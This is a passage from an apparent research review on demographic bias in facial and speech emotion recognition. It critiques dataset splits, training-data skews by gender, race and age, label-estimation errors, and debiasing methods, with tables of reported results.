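DISFA has one Black and one Indian participant. Matching the racial mix across the training, validation and test sets would mean putting 55% of each person's frames in the training set, which would break the rule that nobody may appear in two sets. Hu and colleagues kept the rule and put both people in the test set. As a result, the training set is 93% white, the validation set is entirely white and the test set is 56% white. DISFA's only teenager and both of its participants in their thirties also appear only in the test set.

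Putting the only Black participant in the test set is defensible, because otherwise the model couldn't be tested on a Black face at all. But this leaves no Black participants in the training data, and the result depends on one person, whose face may be harder or easier to read than most. Cross-validation wouldn't solve this. Each of the 27 people would get a turn in the test set, but when it was the Black participant's turn, the training data would again include no other Black person.

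A group must have at least three people to be represented in all three sets, and at least 20 to be split exactly 55:15:30, into 11, 3 and 6. The same minimums apply to each combination of attributes, such as older Asian women.

The new split of GFT fixes one problem but creates another. The dataset's Asian participants contribute 2,641 frames, about as many as two average participants. These frames were all in the training set in the old split and are all in the test set in the new one, so models are now tested on Asian participants without having trained on any. The validation set has only white participants, so researchers choose between models without knowing how they perform on anyone else.

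The age comparison on GFT is weaker still. All of its participants fall within the protocol's 20 to 29 age band, so the published age scores apparently compare single years of age. The test set has between 1,249 and 1,659 frames for each of the ages 24, 25, 26 and 27, or about one person per age, so a gap between 24-year-olds and 25-year-olds is a gap between two individuals.

### Action units, valence and arousal

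In *Bridging the Gap*, Hu and colleagues found much larger disparities for action units (individual facial movements) than for expressions. They compared how often each of 16 models predicted an action unit in different racial groups. Averaged over the action units, the gap between the highest and lowest group was 19 to 40 percentage points on DISFA but only 3 to 4 on EmotioNet. They attribute the smaller gap to EmotioNet's varied photographs. The number of people is a simpler explanation, since EmotioNet's test set has 1,191 images of Black people and 814 of Indian people, while DISFA has only one Black person and one Indian person.

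Subtracting the lowest group's score from the highest can also make a fair model look unfair when groups are small. Suppose a model detects a facial movement 70% of the time in every group, and the test set has five examples per group. By chance alone, the expected gap is 22 points between two groups and 57 points across nine. *Rethinking Affect Analysis* reports gaps in detection rates of 46 to 62 points across nine age bands on RAF-AU, a test set with only 20 people aged 70 or over, and 3 to 7 points between women and men, who number over 700 each. It concludes that the models are fair by gender and unfair by age. The models may well be worse for some ages, but chance could have produced much of that pattern even if they were equally accurate for every group.

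This is worse for rare movements. Action unit 20, a stretching of the lips, appears in 156 of EmotioNet's images. The matching failed for this unit and put 4% of those images in the test set instead of 30%. That is seven images, too few to cover nine age bands.

The two papers' overall scores also differ here. AUNets, a specialised model, had the best F1 on EmotioNet in both, but its score rose from 62.8 in the earlier paper to 82.8 in the later one, on the same split. On GFT, ME-GraphAU fell from second of 16 models to second from last in a larger set of models. The earlier paper cites ME-GraphAU as proof that there is no inherent trade-off between fairness and accuracy, saying it was almost as accurate as AUNets and fairer on every dataset. But in that paper's own figures for GFT, AUNets had the smaller disparity for age, gender and race.

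For valence and arousal, Hu and colleagues compare the CCC for all images with the average over groups. In the later paper, the best model, FUXI, scores 74.0 out of 100 overall, 73.6 averaged over genders, 73.5 over races and 73.2 over ages. The differences are small, but as with F1, the average could hide one group with a much lower score. For valence alone, the average over races is slightly above the overall score, 84.5 against 84.2. Hu and colleagues attribute this to better performance on the races with the most images. But that would lower the average relative to the overall score, because the average gives those races less weight than they have in the dataset. The 0.3 gap may only reflect differences in how widely each group's labels vary.

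### A video dataset built with matched sets

Unlike Hu and colleagues, who were limited to the people in existing data, González-González and colleagues could recruit participants. Their BAH dataset has 1,427 videos of 300 adults across Canada, who recorded themselves at home answering up to seven questions from an on-screen avatar. One question is about something they enjoy but wish they would stop doing. Experts marked the moments when a person seemed ambivalent or hesitant, so that online health programmes might one day detect when someone is unsure about, for example, giving up smoking. Competitions in 2025 and 2026 used part of the data.

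The recruits are 52% female and 54% white, with 21% Asian, 11% mixed and 10% Black participants. González-González and colleagues put 195 people in the training set, 30 in the validation set and 75 in the test set. No one is in more than one set, and the sets have similar distributions of gender, age and ethnicity. A group that makes up 10% of the recruits has about 29 people, which is enough for it to appear in all three sets, but only about three of them would be in the validation set.

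The sets differ in behaviour. In the training set, 74% of participants show ambivalence or hesitancy at least once, compared with 90% in the validation set and 100% in the test set. This is probably because test participants answered more questions. The 75 of them have 525 videos, so each answered all seven questions, while training participants answered four on average. Only 113 of the 300 participants answered all seven, and a random draw of 75 people would almost never come entirely from that group. People who answer every question may differ from those who skip some, whatever their age or ethnic group.

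The main benchmarks have no results by group. Their overall scores are also low. When judged frame by frame, the best combination of voice, face and text gets an average F1 of 0.559 over the two classes, not far above the 0.446 for a model that never detects ambivalence.

In one further experiment, González-González and colleagues compare ages and sexes after adapting a face model to each test participant using that person's own videos. The best method that needed no labels for the new person raised the average F1 from 0.489 to 0.542. With most methods, scores were highest for people aged 35 to 44 and lowest for those aged 25 to 34, even though the younger band is the largest in the dataset, with 38% of the participants. If the test set has the same age distribution as the full dataset, only about 13 of its members are 45 or older, spread over three bands, so the results for those bands are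 weak evidence.

Women scored slightly higher than men with most methods. For three of the methods, the women's scores are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.52, each within 0.01 of the overall average. Individual participants' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a difference of up to about 0.05 between the sexes could be chance. The dataset also records each participant's ethnicity, and the sets are matched on it, but González-González and colleagues give no results by ethnicity.

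## Balanced training images and the gaps that remain by gender, race and age

A matched split leaves the training images as skewed as the dataset they come from. To test how much this matters, researchers have deliberately altered training sets and measured the effect on the models. They distinguish two kinds of bias. Representational bias means that a group is scarce throughout the dataset. Stereotypical bias means that a group is tied to particular labels, as when most happy faces are women's and most angry faces are men's. Making the groups equal in size corrects only representational bias, because stereotypical bias remains unless the groups are balanced within each label.

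AffectNet has almost no representational bias by gender but considerable stereotypical bias. *Less can be more* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues, 2024) reports that women make up 50.5% of the dataset's training images, but 59.5% of the happy faces and 28.1% of the angry ones. Of the men's faces, 12.7% are labelled angry, compared with 4.9% of the women's. A model can lower its training error by treating a male face as weak evidence of anger, much as a depression model can treat a high voice as evidence of depression. The new AffectNet split by Hu and colleagues keeps this skew.

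### Removing women from one emotion, or from all of them

In *Gender Stereotyping Impact in Facial Expression Recognition*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2022) used FER+, a set of small greyscale photographs from web searches. They first removed images until each emotion had equal numbers of women and men. Then they removed some or all of the women, or of the men, from a single emotion and trained a simple network on the remaining images, ten times for each version. Every extreme version had about 9,475 images. The table shows the percentage of angry and happy test faces that the models recognised.

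| Training images | Angry men | Angry women | Happy men | Happy women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 76.3 | 73.2 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| No women among the angry faces | 81.3 | 51.9 | 87.9 | 88.4 |
| No men among the angry faces | 55.9 | 76.0 | 89.8 | 88.0 |
| No women among the happy faces | 74.4 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 78.0 |
| No men among the happy faces | 74.2 | 67.7 | 72.9 | 87.9 |

Balancing the training images reduced the gap for anger from 29 points under the worst skew to 3, and the gap for happiness from 15 points to almost none. The larger gaps came mostly from losses in the group missing from the training images, and the other group gained little.

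The 2022 study also reported a "safe zone" in which a mild gender skew did no visible harm. The zone extended down to about 44% women for anger and about 38% of either gender for happiness. By that standard, the unmodified FER+ is too skewed for anger, where women make up 36% of the faces, and just acceptable for happiness, where men make up 39%.

When trained on balanced images, the models still recognised disgust in 45% of the men who showed it and 37% of the women. The published averages are consistent with a test set of only 16 disgusted men and 15 disgusted women, so this apparent gap amounts to about one face.

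*Less can be more* repeated the experiment on AffectNet with 117,375 training images per version and added a test of representational bias. Removing women from the training images for every emotion left the models' detection rate, averaged over the emotions, only 6 percentage points lower for women than for men. Removing all the men left the rate 7 points lower for men than for women. Anger was the exception, with a detection rate 24 points lower for women than for men when the training set had no women.

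Removing women from only the angry faces had a much worse effect, leaving angry women 44 points behind. Removing men from those faces left angry men 47 points behind. The same removals from neutral faces produced gaps of 69 and 76 points. This time no level of skew was safe, and the researchers suspect that a larger training set lets a model learn a weaker pattern. The 2022 result is therefore weak evidence that a mild skew is harmless in a large dataset.

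A model trained on no women recognizes anger in women better than one trained on thousands of women who are never angry. Training only on men gives the model no data linking gender to any expression, so it applies what it learned from men's brows and mouths to women. A model trained on happy, sad and neutral women but no angry ones can learn that a woman's face rules out anger. Adding more images of women showing the other emotions would strengthen that rule.

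### Measuring both faults, for gender and for race

Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Heritage*, extended the method to race and asked whether measurements of a dataset predict the bias of a model trained on it. Using AffectNet again, they varied the share of women or of white people in every emotion, only among happy faces, or in opposite directions among angry and sad faces. With three repeats, they trained 198 models.

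They measured representational bias through the effective number of groups:

effective number = exp( −Σ p ln p )

Here p is each group's share of the images. Two groups of equal size give 2, while a 90:10 division gives 1.38, so the shortfall from 2 measures the bias. For stereotypical bias they used Cramér's V:

V = √( (χ² / n) / min(groups − 1, emotions − 1) )

In this formula, n is the number of images, and χ² measures how far the counts for each combination of gender and emotion, such as "angry woman", depart from what they would be if the two were unrelated. V ranges from 0, when every emotion has the same mix of groups, to 1. For gender in the original AffectNet, V is 0.19.

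They measured the trained models in seven ways. One is a version of statistical parity that gives every true expression equal weight within each group. A perfect model therefore scores zero even if one group smiles more in the test images, which removes the main objection to the parity scores of Hu and colleagues. Another, overall disparity, measures how far the other groups fall short of the best-recognised group for each expression. If a model detects 80% of angry men and 60% of angry women, the women's shortfall is a quarter of the men's rate.

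Cramér's V predicted the parity score fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Across all the experiments, no measure of representational bias had a correlation stronger than 0.15 with any measure of model bias. In the experiments without stereotypical bias, however, a related measure of representation had a correlation of 0.83 with overall disparity. Scarcity therefore has a consistent effect, but stereotypical bias easily masks it. These correlations measure how reliably the two kinds of score rise together, not the size of the harm.

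For gender, skewing angry and sad faces in opposite directions generally did more harm than skewing happy faces alone, although Cramér's V scores the happy-only skew higher because happy faces are so numerous. Removing women from the manipulated emotion also raised the models' overall error by up to 5 percentage points, so both fairness and accuracy fell in this setting. The test images were less skewed than the altered training sets. If they had been equally skewed, using gender as a cue to emotion would have improved accuracy.

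The results for race were less clear. Three of the seven measures roughly doubled when every happy training face was white. The same three barely changed when no happy face was white, perhaps because only one group had lost its happy examples instead of four. In general, the race scores started higher than the gender scores and responded less to the manipulation.

Some of that high starting point is probably noise. The test set has about 500 images per expression, and if its racial mix resembles the training set's, about 30 of those show East Asian people and 30 show Middle Eastern people. Even if a model's true detection rate were 60% for every group, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 17 points between the best and worst of five racial groups, compared with 3 or 4 points between women and men.

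Balancing by race also kept only 26% of AffectNet's training images, compared with 83% for gender. The researchers had to drop Indian and Southeast Asian people because there were too few of them, and each remaining group had 173 disgusted faces. The race models trained on about an eighth as many images as the gender models, and their error was about 8% higher.

Developers could try to fill such gaps with generated images, but these can bring the stereotypes back. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, produced 56,000 faces with eight image generators. Asking for a sad, angry, fearful or disgusted person increased the share of men. In six of the eight generators, more than 80% of the faces looked 20 to 39 years old. A developer would therefore have to specify the age, gender and race in each request.

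### Giving older faces more weight

Scarcity of images is a more serious problem for age than for gender. Gaya-Morey, Manresa-Yee and colleagues (2025) pooled 24 datasets in *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning* and found that 55% of the images showed people aged 20 to 40 and only 7% showed people over 60.

FACES, a set of studio photographs, is unusually well balanced by age. It has nearly equal numbers of young, middle-aged and older adults, who each posed the same expressions. Yet models trained on it had an average F1 of 0.37 on the other datasets, compared with 0.61 for models trained on AffectNet. Balance did not make up for having only 171 people, all photographed under the same studio lighting.

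An alternative to collecting balanced images is to change how much each image counts. Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the gap in FER*, estimated the ages of the people in 257,168 AffectNet images with MiVOLO, a network whose estimates are off by about five years on average. They then weighted each image's contribution to the training error:

weight = images in the rarest combination / images in this combination

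A developer can weight training images so that every combination of expression and age group, such as "neutral, 60 or over", contributes equally, without discarding any images. If the rarest combination has 100 images and another has 10,000, each image in the larger one gets a hundredth of the weight of an image in the rarest.

The table gives the F1 of three networks before and after this weighting.

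| Network | Children | Adults under 60 | Older adults | Adult–older gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 0.778 → 0.757 | 0.831 → 0.804 | 0.733 → 0.762 | 0.098 → 0.042 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.744 → 0.759 | 0.826 → 0.842 | 0.754 → 0.804 | 0.073 → 0.037 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.781 → 0.770 | 0.845 → 0.852 | 0.753 → 0.814 | 0.092 → 0.038 |

The gap between adults and older people shrank by 49% to 59%, depending on the network. With MobileNetV3, nearly half of the reduction came from worse results for adults. Results for children improved little, and with ConvNeXt the gap between children and adults widened from 0.064 to 0.083.

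Two other remedies, each combined with age weighting, were less consistent. One trained the network to estimate age as well as expression, and the other supplied the estimated age as an input. Training on both tasks improved results for older people in two of the networks but slightly widened their gap in the Swin Transformer. *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition*, an earlier study on RAF-DB, found that rotating, cropping and mirroring training images made a model more accurate but did not by itself remove the bias.

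The largest improvement was on neutral faces, which the unweighted models often classified as sad or angry in older people. The models made the opposite error with children, classifying sad and angry faces as neutral. Because the weighting corrects both scarcity and stereotypical bias, the experiment can't show which caused the errors.

Part of the gap could also reflect differences between photo studios, because the test photographs of adults came from five datasets and those of children from four, but every older face came from FACES. FACES includes younger adults too, so Gaya-Morey and colleagues could have compared age groups within that dataset.

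### How much of the age gap is in the faces

Wang (2026), in *Faces or Models?*, made that comparison. FACES has 58 people aged 19 to 31, 56 aged 39 to 55 and 57 aged 69 to 80, with two photographs of each person for each of six expressions. Wang tested five published models without retraining them, two of them trained on AffectNet and three on RAF-DB.

All five models were less accurate with each step up in age. The best model's accuracy fell from 92.0% on young faces to 78.2% on older ones, and the weakest model's fell from 61.5% to 46.8%. The gaps between young and older faces ranged from 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points. They remained after adjusting for lighting, face size and the intensity of the expressions, and after cropping the pictures differently. However, a looser crop lowered the RAF-DB models' accuracy on young faces by 26 to 44 points, more than the gap between young and older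 faces.

People also find these older faces harder to read. In an earlier study, 154 raters picked an expression for each photograph, and they chose the intended one for 85% of the young faces and 76% of the older ones. Older raters had the same difficulty with older faces as younger raters did. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell from young to older faces, both for the raters and for the models when they had to choose from the same six expressions.

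| Expression | AffectNet models | RAF-DB models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −60.7 | −9.7 | −11.3 |
| Sadness | −10.5 | −1.3 | −12.8 |
| Disgust | −1.3 | −30.5 | −13.1 |
| Fear | 0.0 | −37.3 | −1.9 |
| Happiness | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| Anger | +2.2 | −18.7 | −11.4 |
| All | −11.7 | −16.3 | −8.6 |

Wang concludes that most of the gap lies in the models, which is clearly true for some expressions. In the bottom row, however, the human gap is nearly three quarters as large as the AffectNet models' gap and about half as large as the RAF-DB models'. Neutral faces account for most of the AffectNet models' losses. On the other five expressions, those models lost 2 points on average, while people lost 8.

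The AffectNet models labelled 62% of the neutral older faces sad or angry. This makes their good result for angry older people less impressive, because a model that labels older faces angry too often will also label most of the angry ones correctly. Gaya-Morey and colleagues found the same confusion in three other networks trained on AffectNet, so it is unlikely to be specific to one model, though both studies used the same 57 older people.

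Wang measured how far points on the face moved from each person's neutral photograph, without using an expression model, and trained a simple classifier on those movements alone. With 36 people from each age group in the training set, the classifier was right for 87.1% of young and 78.8% of older people. A shortage of older people in training can't explain the gap, which suggests a real difference in the faces. Older adults also seemed to differ more from one another in how they showed anger, fear and happiness, but those differences were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

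To find out how well the models could do with suitable training, Wang kept their features fixed and replaced only the final layer, which predicts the expression from those features. Wang trained the new layer on 36 people from FACES, who were all young, all older, or half of each. The table gives the percentage correct on people not used in training.

| Model | Older people: trained on young | Older people: trained on half and half | Older people: trained on older | Young people: trained on young |
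|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCS, AffectNet | 87.8 | 93.5 | 93.9 | 98.5 |
| POSTER++, AffectNet | 86.6 | 93.3 | 93.7 | 97.6 |
| QCS, RAF-DB | 78.2 | 86.5 | 89.1 | 96.6 |
| POSTER++, RAF-DB | 73.7 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 94.7 |
| NLA, RAF-DB | 74.5 | 81.3 | 83.2 | 94.2 |

Training on older people instead of young ones raised accuracy on older faces by 6 to 14 points, and training on an equal mix of the two achieved 76% to 94% of that gain. Balancing the groups therefore helps for age, and it required no extra people, only a different choice of 36. Even the layer trained entirely on young people beat the original models on older faces by 9 to 28 points, although it had one fewer expression to choose from, which makes the task easier. Much of the original models' error may therefore come from the change from internet to studio photographs.

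Wang reports that training on older people reduced the gap to about 4 points or less. This overstates the improvement because accuracy on young people also fell, from 94.2% to 87.3% or lower for NLA. When each age group is tested with the layer trained on its own age, accuracy is still 4 to 11 points lower for older people, close to the gaps found with the raters and the movement classifier.

### Whether a harder face excuses the error

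Models can lose less accuracy on older faces than people do, so the 8.6 points that human raters lost shouldn't be treated as an acceptable gap for a model. On disgust, raters lost 13 points, while the AffectNet models lost 1. These models also misclassified 56% of the older neutral faces that at least nine out of ten raters recognised as neutral, so the difficulty of the faces can't excuse those errors.

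The cause of an error gap makes little difference to the person being judged. A care home that used one of these models to watch for distress would get false alarms about many calm residents and few about calm younger staff. Equal opportunity and equalized odds reflect this, because both compare error rates whatever their cause. A gap that remains after the best available training is still a reason to avoid acting on the output for the affected group, or to have a person check it.

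The remedy depends on the cause of the gap. More or better-weighted images should help if older faces are scarce or tied to certain labels. But if older people move their faces less uniformly, some of the gap will remain even if the training images are perfectly balanced. FACES also can't rule out that some older participants may have been worse at acting disgust on request, because its expressions are posed. That would make the measured gap larger than the one in everyday life.

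### When software supplies the demographic labels

FACES records real ages, but AffectNet and FER+ have no demographic labels, so the gender and race experiments relied on FairFace, a network that estimates age, gender and race from a photograph. Labelling images this way is now routine. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes an emotion recogniser whose developers could not analyse fairness until they had added labels with FairFace.

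FairFace is good at classifying apparent gender but much weaker on other attributes. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) cites accuracies of 94% for gender, 93.7% for race among white people, 75.4% for race among everyone else, and 60% for age band. *Fairness is in the details* (2025) found 97% accuracy for gender on photographs of celebrities, but the software sometimes labelled a face in the background. Wei and colleagues merged Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces into one category because FairFace separated them poorly. Nineteen human raters also confused these groups, so better software may not solve the problem. *Biased Heritage* kept Latino and Middle Eastern people separate, which makes its results for race less certain than those for gender.

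Errors in these labels affect training and testing differently. In training, they make the change in gender or age balance smaller than intended. If FairFace misjudges the gender of 5% of women and 5% of men, the "all-male" version of AffectNet contained about 6,000 women, which may partly explain why removing women did so little harm. MiVOLO's errors similarly put some 57-year-olds in the over-60 group, but Gaya-Morey and colleagues tested on people whose age group was known, so these errors don't affect the gap they measured.

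In testing, random errors in group labels mix the groups and make a model's accuracy look more similar across them. Suppose a test set has 930 younger and 70 older people, and a model is right for 80% of the younger and 50% of the older. Software that estimates age correctly labels 60% of the older people but also labels 4% of the younger people as older. The group labelled "older" then contains 42 older and 37 younger people. The model is right for 64% of this group and 79% of the group labelled "younger", so the measured gap is 15 points instead of the true 30.

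*Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) shows that guessed labels can overstate or understate a disparity when the labelling errors are related to the outcome. For example, age-estimation software might label older people with smooth skin as younger. If their expressions are also easier to read, the faces left in the "older" group are the hardest to read, and the gap looks larger than it is. High labelling accuracy is therefore not enough to measure a gap correctly. In *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (2021), the best software for estimating bias was in some cases the one whose errors were most unevenly divided between the groups.

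There is some evidence that FairFace's gender errors don't depend on expression. Wei and colleagues found that it correctly classified at least 97% of the faces of each gender for all six emotions. However, the faces were generated and may look more typically male or female than real ones.

Estimates of skin tone have measurement errors of their own. *TrustSkin* compared two ways of grouping the same AffectNet test images. The usual one calculates an angle from the colour of the skin in the image:

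angle = arctan( (lightness − 50) / yellowness )

Skin counts as light above 55° and dark below 30°. A face with a yellowness of 15 scores 45° (medium) when photographed at a lightness of 65, but 18° (dark) in dimmer light, at a lightness of 55. The alternative uses lightness and hue, with wider bands and a special rule for brown tones, and would classify the face as medium in both photographs.

Both analyses used the same emotion model and predictions, but the gap in F1 between the best and worst skin-tone groups was 0.050 with the angle and 0.080 with lightness and hue. The gap in detection rates rose from 0.091 to 0.106. The researchers suggest that the angle mixes lighter-skinned people into the dark group and so hides part of the disparity. This is plausible, and a larger measured gap can therefore reflect better measurement. But nobody had measured the skin of the people in these photographs,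 so neither grouping can be checked independently. Lightness and hue also put only 52 of the 2,864 faces in the dark group, about six or seven for each of eight expressions, so moving a few faces between groups could account for the difference.

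## Speech emotion models trained on unequal numbers of women and men

In the experiments on faces, tying a gender to particular emotions (stereotypical bias) did more harm than leaving that gender out. Researchers have since run similar experiments on voices, mostly with two collections of English speech.

### Podcast speech and acted speech

MSP-Podcast consists of clips from public podcasts. *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026) describes it as probably the largest speech emotion dataset, with at least five raters per clip. Release 1.12 has 324 hours of speech from 3,513 people and lists their gender but not their age or race. The makers provide fixed training, development and test sets. According to *Vocal Style Factorization for Effective Speaker Recognition in Affective Scenarios* (2023), the first test set in an earlier release had 30 women and 30 men, whose clips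 appeared in no other set. But a few people supply much of the speech, and more of them are men. *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity* (2026) selected speakers with at least 100 clips from two or more episodes, which left 62 men and 37 women.

CREMA-D, the acted dataset that Ogunnubi and colleagues split at random, records the gender, age, race and ethnicity of its 91 actors, 48 men and 43 women aged 20 to 74. It has no official split, and speech emotion researchers have often made their own without publishing the details, which *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) criticises. Several of the studies below use five folds from the EMO-SUPERB benchmark, which keep each actor in a single test fold but differ in composition. *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition*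 (Lin, Chou and Lee, 2025) lists the test clips by group. Dividing those counts by about 82 clips per actor gives these approximate numbers of actors:

| Test fold | Women | Men | Aged 50 or over | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 4 |

Researchers can use CREMA-D to compare women and men, but in three of the five folds any result for Asian speakers is based on only one person.

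### Pretrained model or training data

Most speech emotion systems add a small emotion classifier to a network such as WavLM, which is pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled speech. Either part could favour one gender. To find out which, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained 96 classifiers in *Emo-bias*, pairing each of 15 pretrained networks and one simple sound measurement with each of six datasets.

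Average F1 was slightly higher for women than for men in most datasets, but the gaps for single emotions were much larger. On MSP-Podcast, average F1 was 0.4 points higher for men, but F1 was 8.0 points higher for women on anger and 8.7 points higher for men on contempt. The pattern of gaps varied between datasets but was similar across pretrained networks, which suggests that the gaps come from the training data.

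Two further tests supported this. The gender gap for each emotion correlated with how much more common that emotion was among one gender in the data, at 0.62 to 0.96 on CREMA-D, depending on the network, and 0.22 to 0.48 on MSP-Podcast. The researchers also measured whether each pretrained network placed women's voices closer than men's to pleasant-sounding speech. This association barely predicted the classifiers' gaps, and the sign of the correlation changed with the recordings used to measure the association.

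Part of the first correlation may come from F1, which rises when a label is more common, as with contempt on AffectNet. If 20% of women's clips and 10% of men's were labelled happy, a classifier with the same detection and false-alarm rates for both could have an F1 score 8 points higher for women. That is about as large as the gaps for happiness and sadness on CREMA-D. A cleaner experiment would change the training data, keep the test data fixed and compare detection rates.

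### The gap that remains at equal numbers

In *EMO-Debias*, Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025) took the emotions that each gender expressed more often in the training data and exaggerated the difference, up to 40 clips from one gender for each clip from the other. At a ratio of 20 to 1, the MSP-Podcast training set has 3,357 angry clips from men and 167 from women, and 2,051 sad clips from women and 102 from men. The test set has the same 33,873 clips at every ratio, 52% of them from women.

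The classifiers use WavLM without adjusting it and can assign several emotions to one clip. The detection gap in the table is the root mean square, across emotions, of the difference between women's and men's detection rates.

| Ratio | MSP-Podcast: F1 | Accuracy | Detection gap | CREMA-D: F1 | Accuracy | Detection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
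| 1:5 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| 1:10 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| 1:20 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| 1:40 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.31 |

Training on equal numbers of women and men instead of a 1:40 ratio reduces the gap by about three fifths on MSP-Podcast and two thirds on CREMA-D. Much of the increase in the gap is already present at a ratio of 1:5, which adds 5 points on MSP-Podcast and 7 on CREMA-D.

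The overall scores are a poor guide to the gender gap. Accuracy here counts every yes-or-no decision about every emotion, so for a clip with two of the eight emotions, answering "no" to all eight would be 75% correct. On MSP-Podcast, the model trained at 1:20 has a higher F1 than the balanced one, although its gender gap is more than twice as large.

Balancing each emotion by gender therefore narrows the gap a great deal, but 8 to 10 points remain. The gap for a single emotion could be larger, because a root mean square of 0.08 over eight emotions could come from seven gaps of zero and one of 23 points. The measure also has no sign, so it doesn't show which gender does worse.

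Some of the remaining gap is due to chance. *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities* reports a gap of 0.06 for a model that guesses at random on the same CREMA-D folds. Random guessing can't favour either gender, so a good part of the balanced model's 0.10 may come from having so few test clips for some emotions. MSP-Podcast has far more, so chance would produce a gap of about 0.04 at most if the model detected half the clips of every emotion in both genders and the clips were independent. Clips from one speaker are not independent, which raises that figure, but the measured 0.08 is more likely to include a real difference.

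### Corrections that use gender labels

*EMO-Debias* then tested 13 debiasing methods on the 1:20 training sets, eight of which use the speakers' gender in training. The table shows a selection of the methods, again with WavLM.

| Correction | Uses gender | MSP-Podcast: F1 | Detection gap | CREMA-D: F1 | Detection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Discard clips until equal | yes | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
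| Give rare groups more weight | yes | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Train on the worst-off group (GADRO) | yes | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Penalise the gap directly | yes | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Adversarial training | yes | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Low-variance regularisation (LVR) | no | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Learning from failure (LfF) | no | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.27 |

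Discarding clips returns the gap to about its size in the 1:1 experiment, but F1 falls well below that of the model trained at 1:1 from the start. By the published counts, discarding leaves about 2,750 of 29,000 training clips on MSP-Podcast and 166 of 1,776 in the first CREMA-D fold. The gap seems to depend mainly on the gender ratio, and F1 on the number of clips.

Weighting keeps every clip, and the researchers recommend it for lowering the gap at a comparable F1. This holds on CREMA-D, but on MSP-Podcast F1 drops from 0.43 to 0.37. Weighting also can't make up for a lack of variety in the training data, as in the first CREMA-D fold, which has only two training clips of sad men.

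Adversarial training, which penalises features that reveal gender, nearly achieved statistical parity, meaning that the model predicted emotions at similar rates for women and men, but it more than doubled the detection gap. The researchers suggest that removing gender also disrupts the relations between emotions that occur together. But the paper gives a 66-point gap in F1 between the genders on CREMA-D for a model whose overall F1 is 0.64. To produce that gap, the model would have to recognise one gender's emotions almost perfectly, far better than any model in the study did, so a calculation error seems more likely.

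### Corrections without demographic labels

Many datasets lack demographic labels, and some developers may not collect them for reasons of privacy. LfF replaces them with a guess about which clips are easy. It trains one model that leans on the commonest patterns and a second that gives each clip this weight:

weight = first model's error / (first model's error + second model's error)

A clip that fits the common pattern, such as one of an angry man in the skewed data, gets a low weight. On MSP-Podcast, none of the five label-free methods brought the gap for WavLM below 0.18. *EMO-Debias* recommends LVR, which makes the features of clips with the same emotion more alike. But with XLS-R, another pretrained network, LVR widened the gap on MSP-Podcast from 0.18 to 0.25.

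*Mitigating Subgroup Disparities* infers the groups instead of using real labels. One version uses software to predict each speaker's gender, which it does correctly for 94.4% of CREMA-D clips. The other ignores gender and sorts the clips into 16 clusters of similar voices. Either kind of group can be used in the corrections above.

In *CO-VADA*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) add training clips with altered voices. They briefly train a first model and rank the clips of each emotion by the model's error. They then convert clips from the easier half to the voices of speakers from the harder half, keeping the original emotion labels. If the first model has learned to associate anger with men, the new clips can include the same anger in a woman's voice. The method assumes that conversion preserves the emotion.

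Here are the results for gender on CREMA-D, starting from the same 1:20 training data.

| Information used | F1 | Detection gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.651 | 0.278 |
| Real gender, weighting | 0.646 | 0.171 |
| Guessed gender, weighting | 0.647 | 0.197 |
| Voice clusters, weighting | 0.642 | 0.237 |
| Voice conversion | 0.653 | 0.233 |

Using guessed gender labels gives three quarters of the improvement that real labels give, and using clusters or voice conversion gives about two fifths. Most of the benefit of voice conversion comes from the added variety rather than the choice of clips, since converting randomly paired clips already lowers the gap to 0.240. The effect also varies by emotion. The gap fell from 0.279 to 0.229 for fear, but only from 0.379 to 0.374 for happiness.

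Voice clusters with weighting lowered the detection gap from 0.183 to 0.147 for race and from 0.153 to 0.140 for age. Averaged over four corrections, the gap fell by 17% for race and 13% for age, but differences in how often the models predicted each emotion hardly changed. These results come from the folds described above, which include only a handful of Asian and older actors. Tsai and colleagues report race and age results as scatter plots, in which voice conversion has one of the best combinations of F1 and fairness on both attributes. In both studies, the training data was artificially skewed only by gender, so neither tests a correction for data in which, for example, most sad speakers are old.

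### Qwen2-Audio, used without training on the dataset

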